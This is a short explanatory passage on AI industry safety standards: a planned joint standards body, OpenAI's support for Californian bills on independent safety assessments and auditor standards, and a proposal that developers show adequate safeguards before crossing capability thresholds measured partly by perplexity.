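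The companies say they want common standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz, and OpenAI supports Californian bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. It has also called for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that every developer demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. That could give the industry a common scale for deciding when a developer must make its case, but the industry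 would still need a common standard for judging whether the case is good enough, and an assessor who does not work for the developer.
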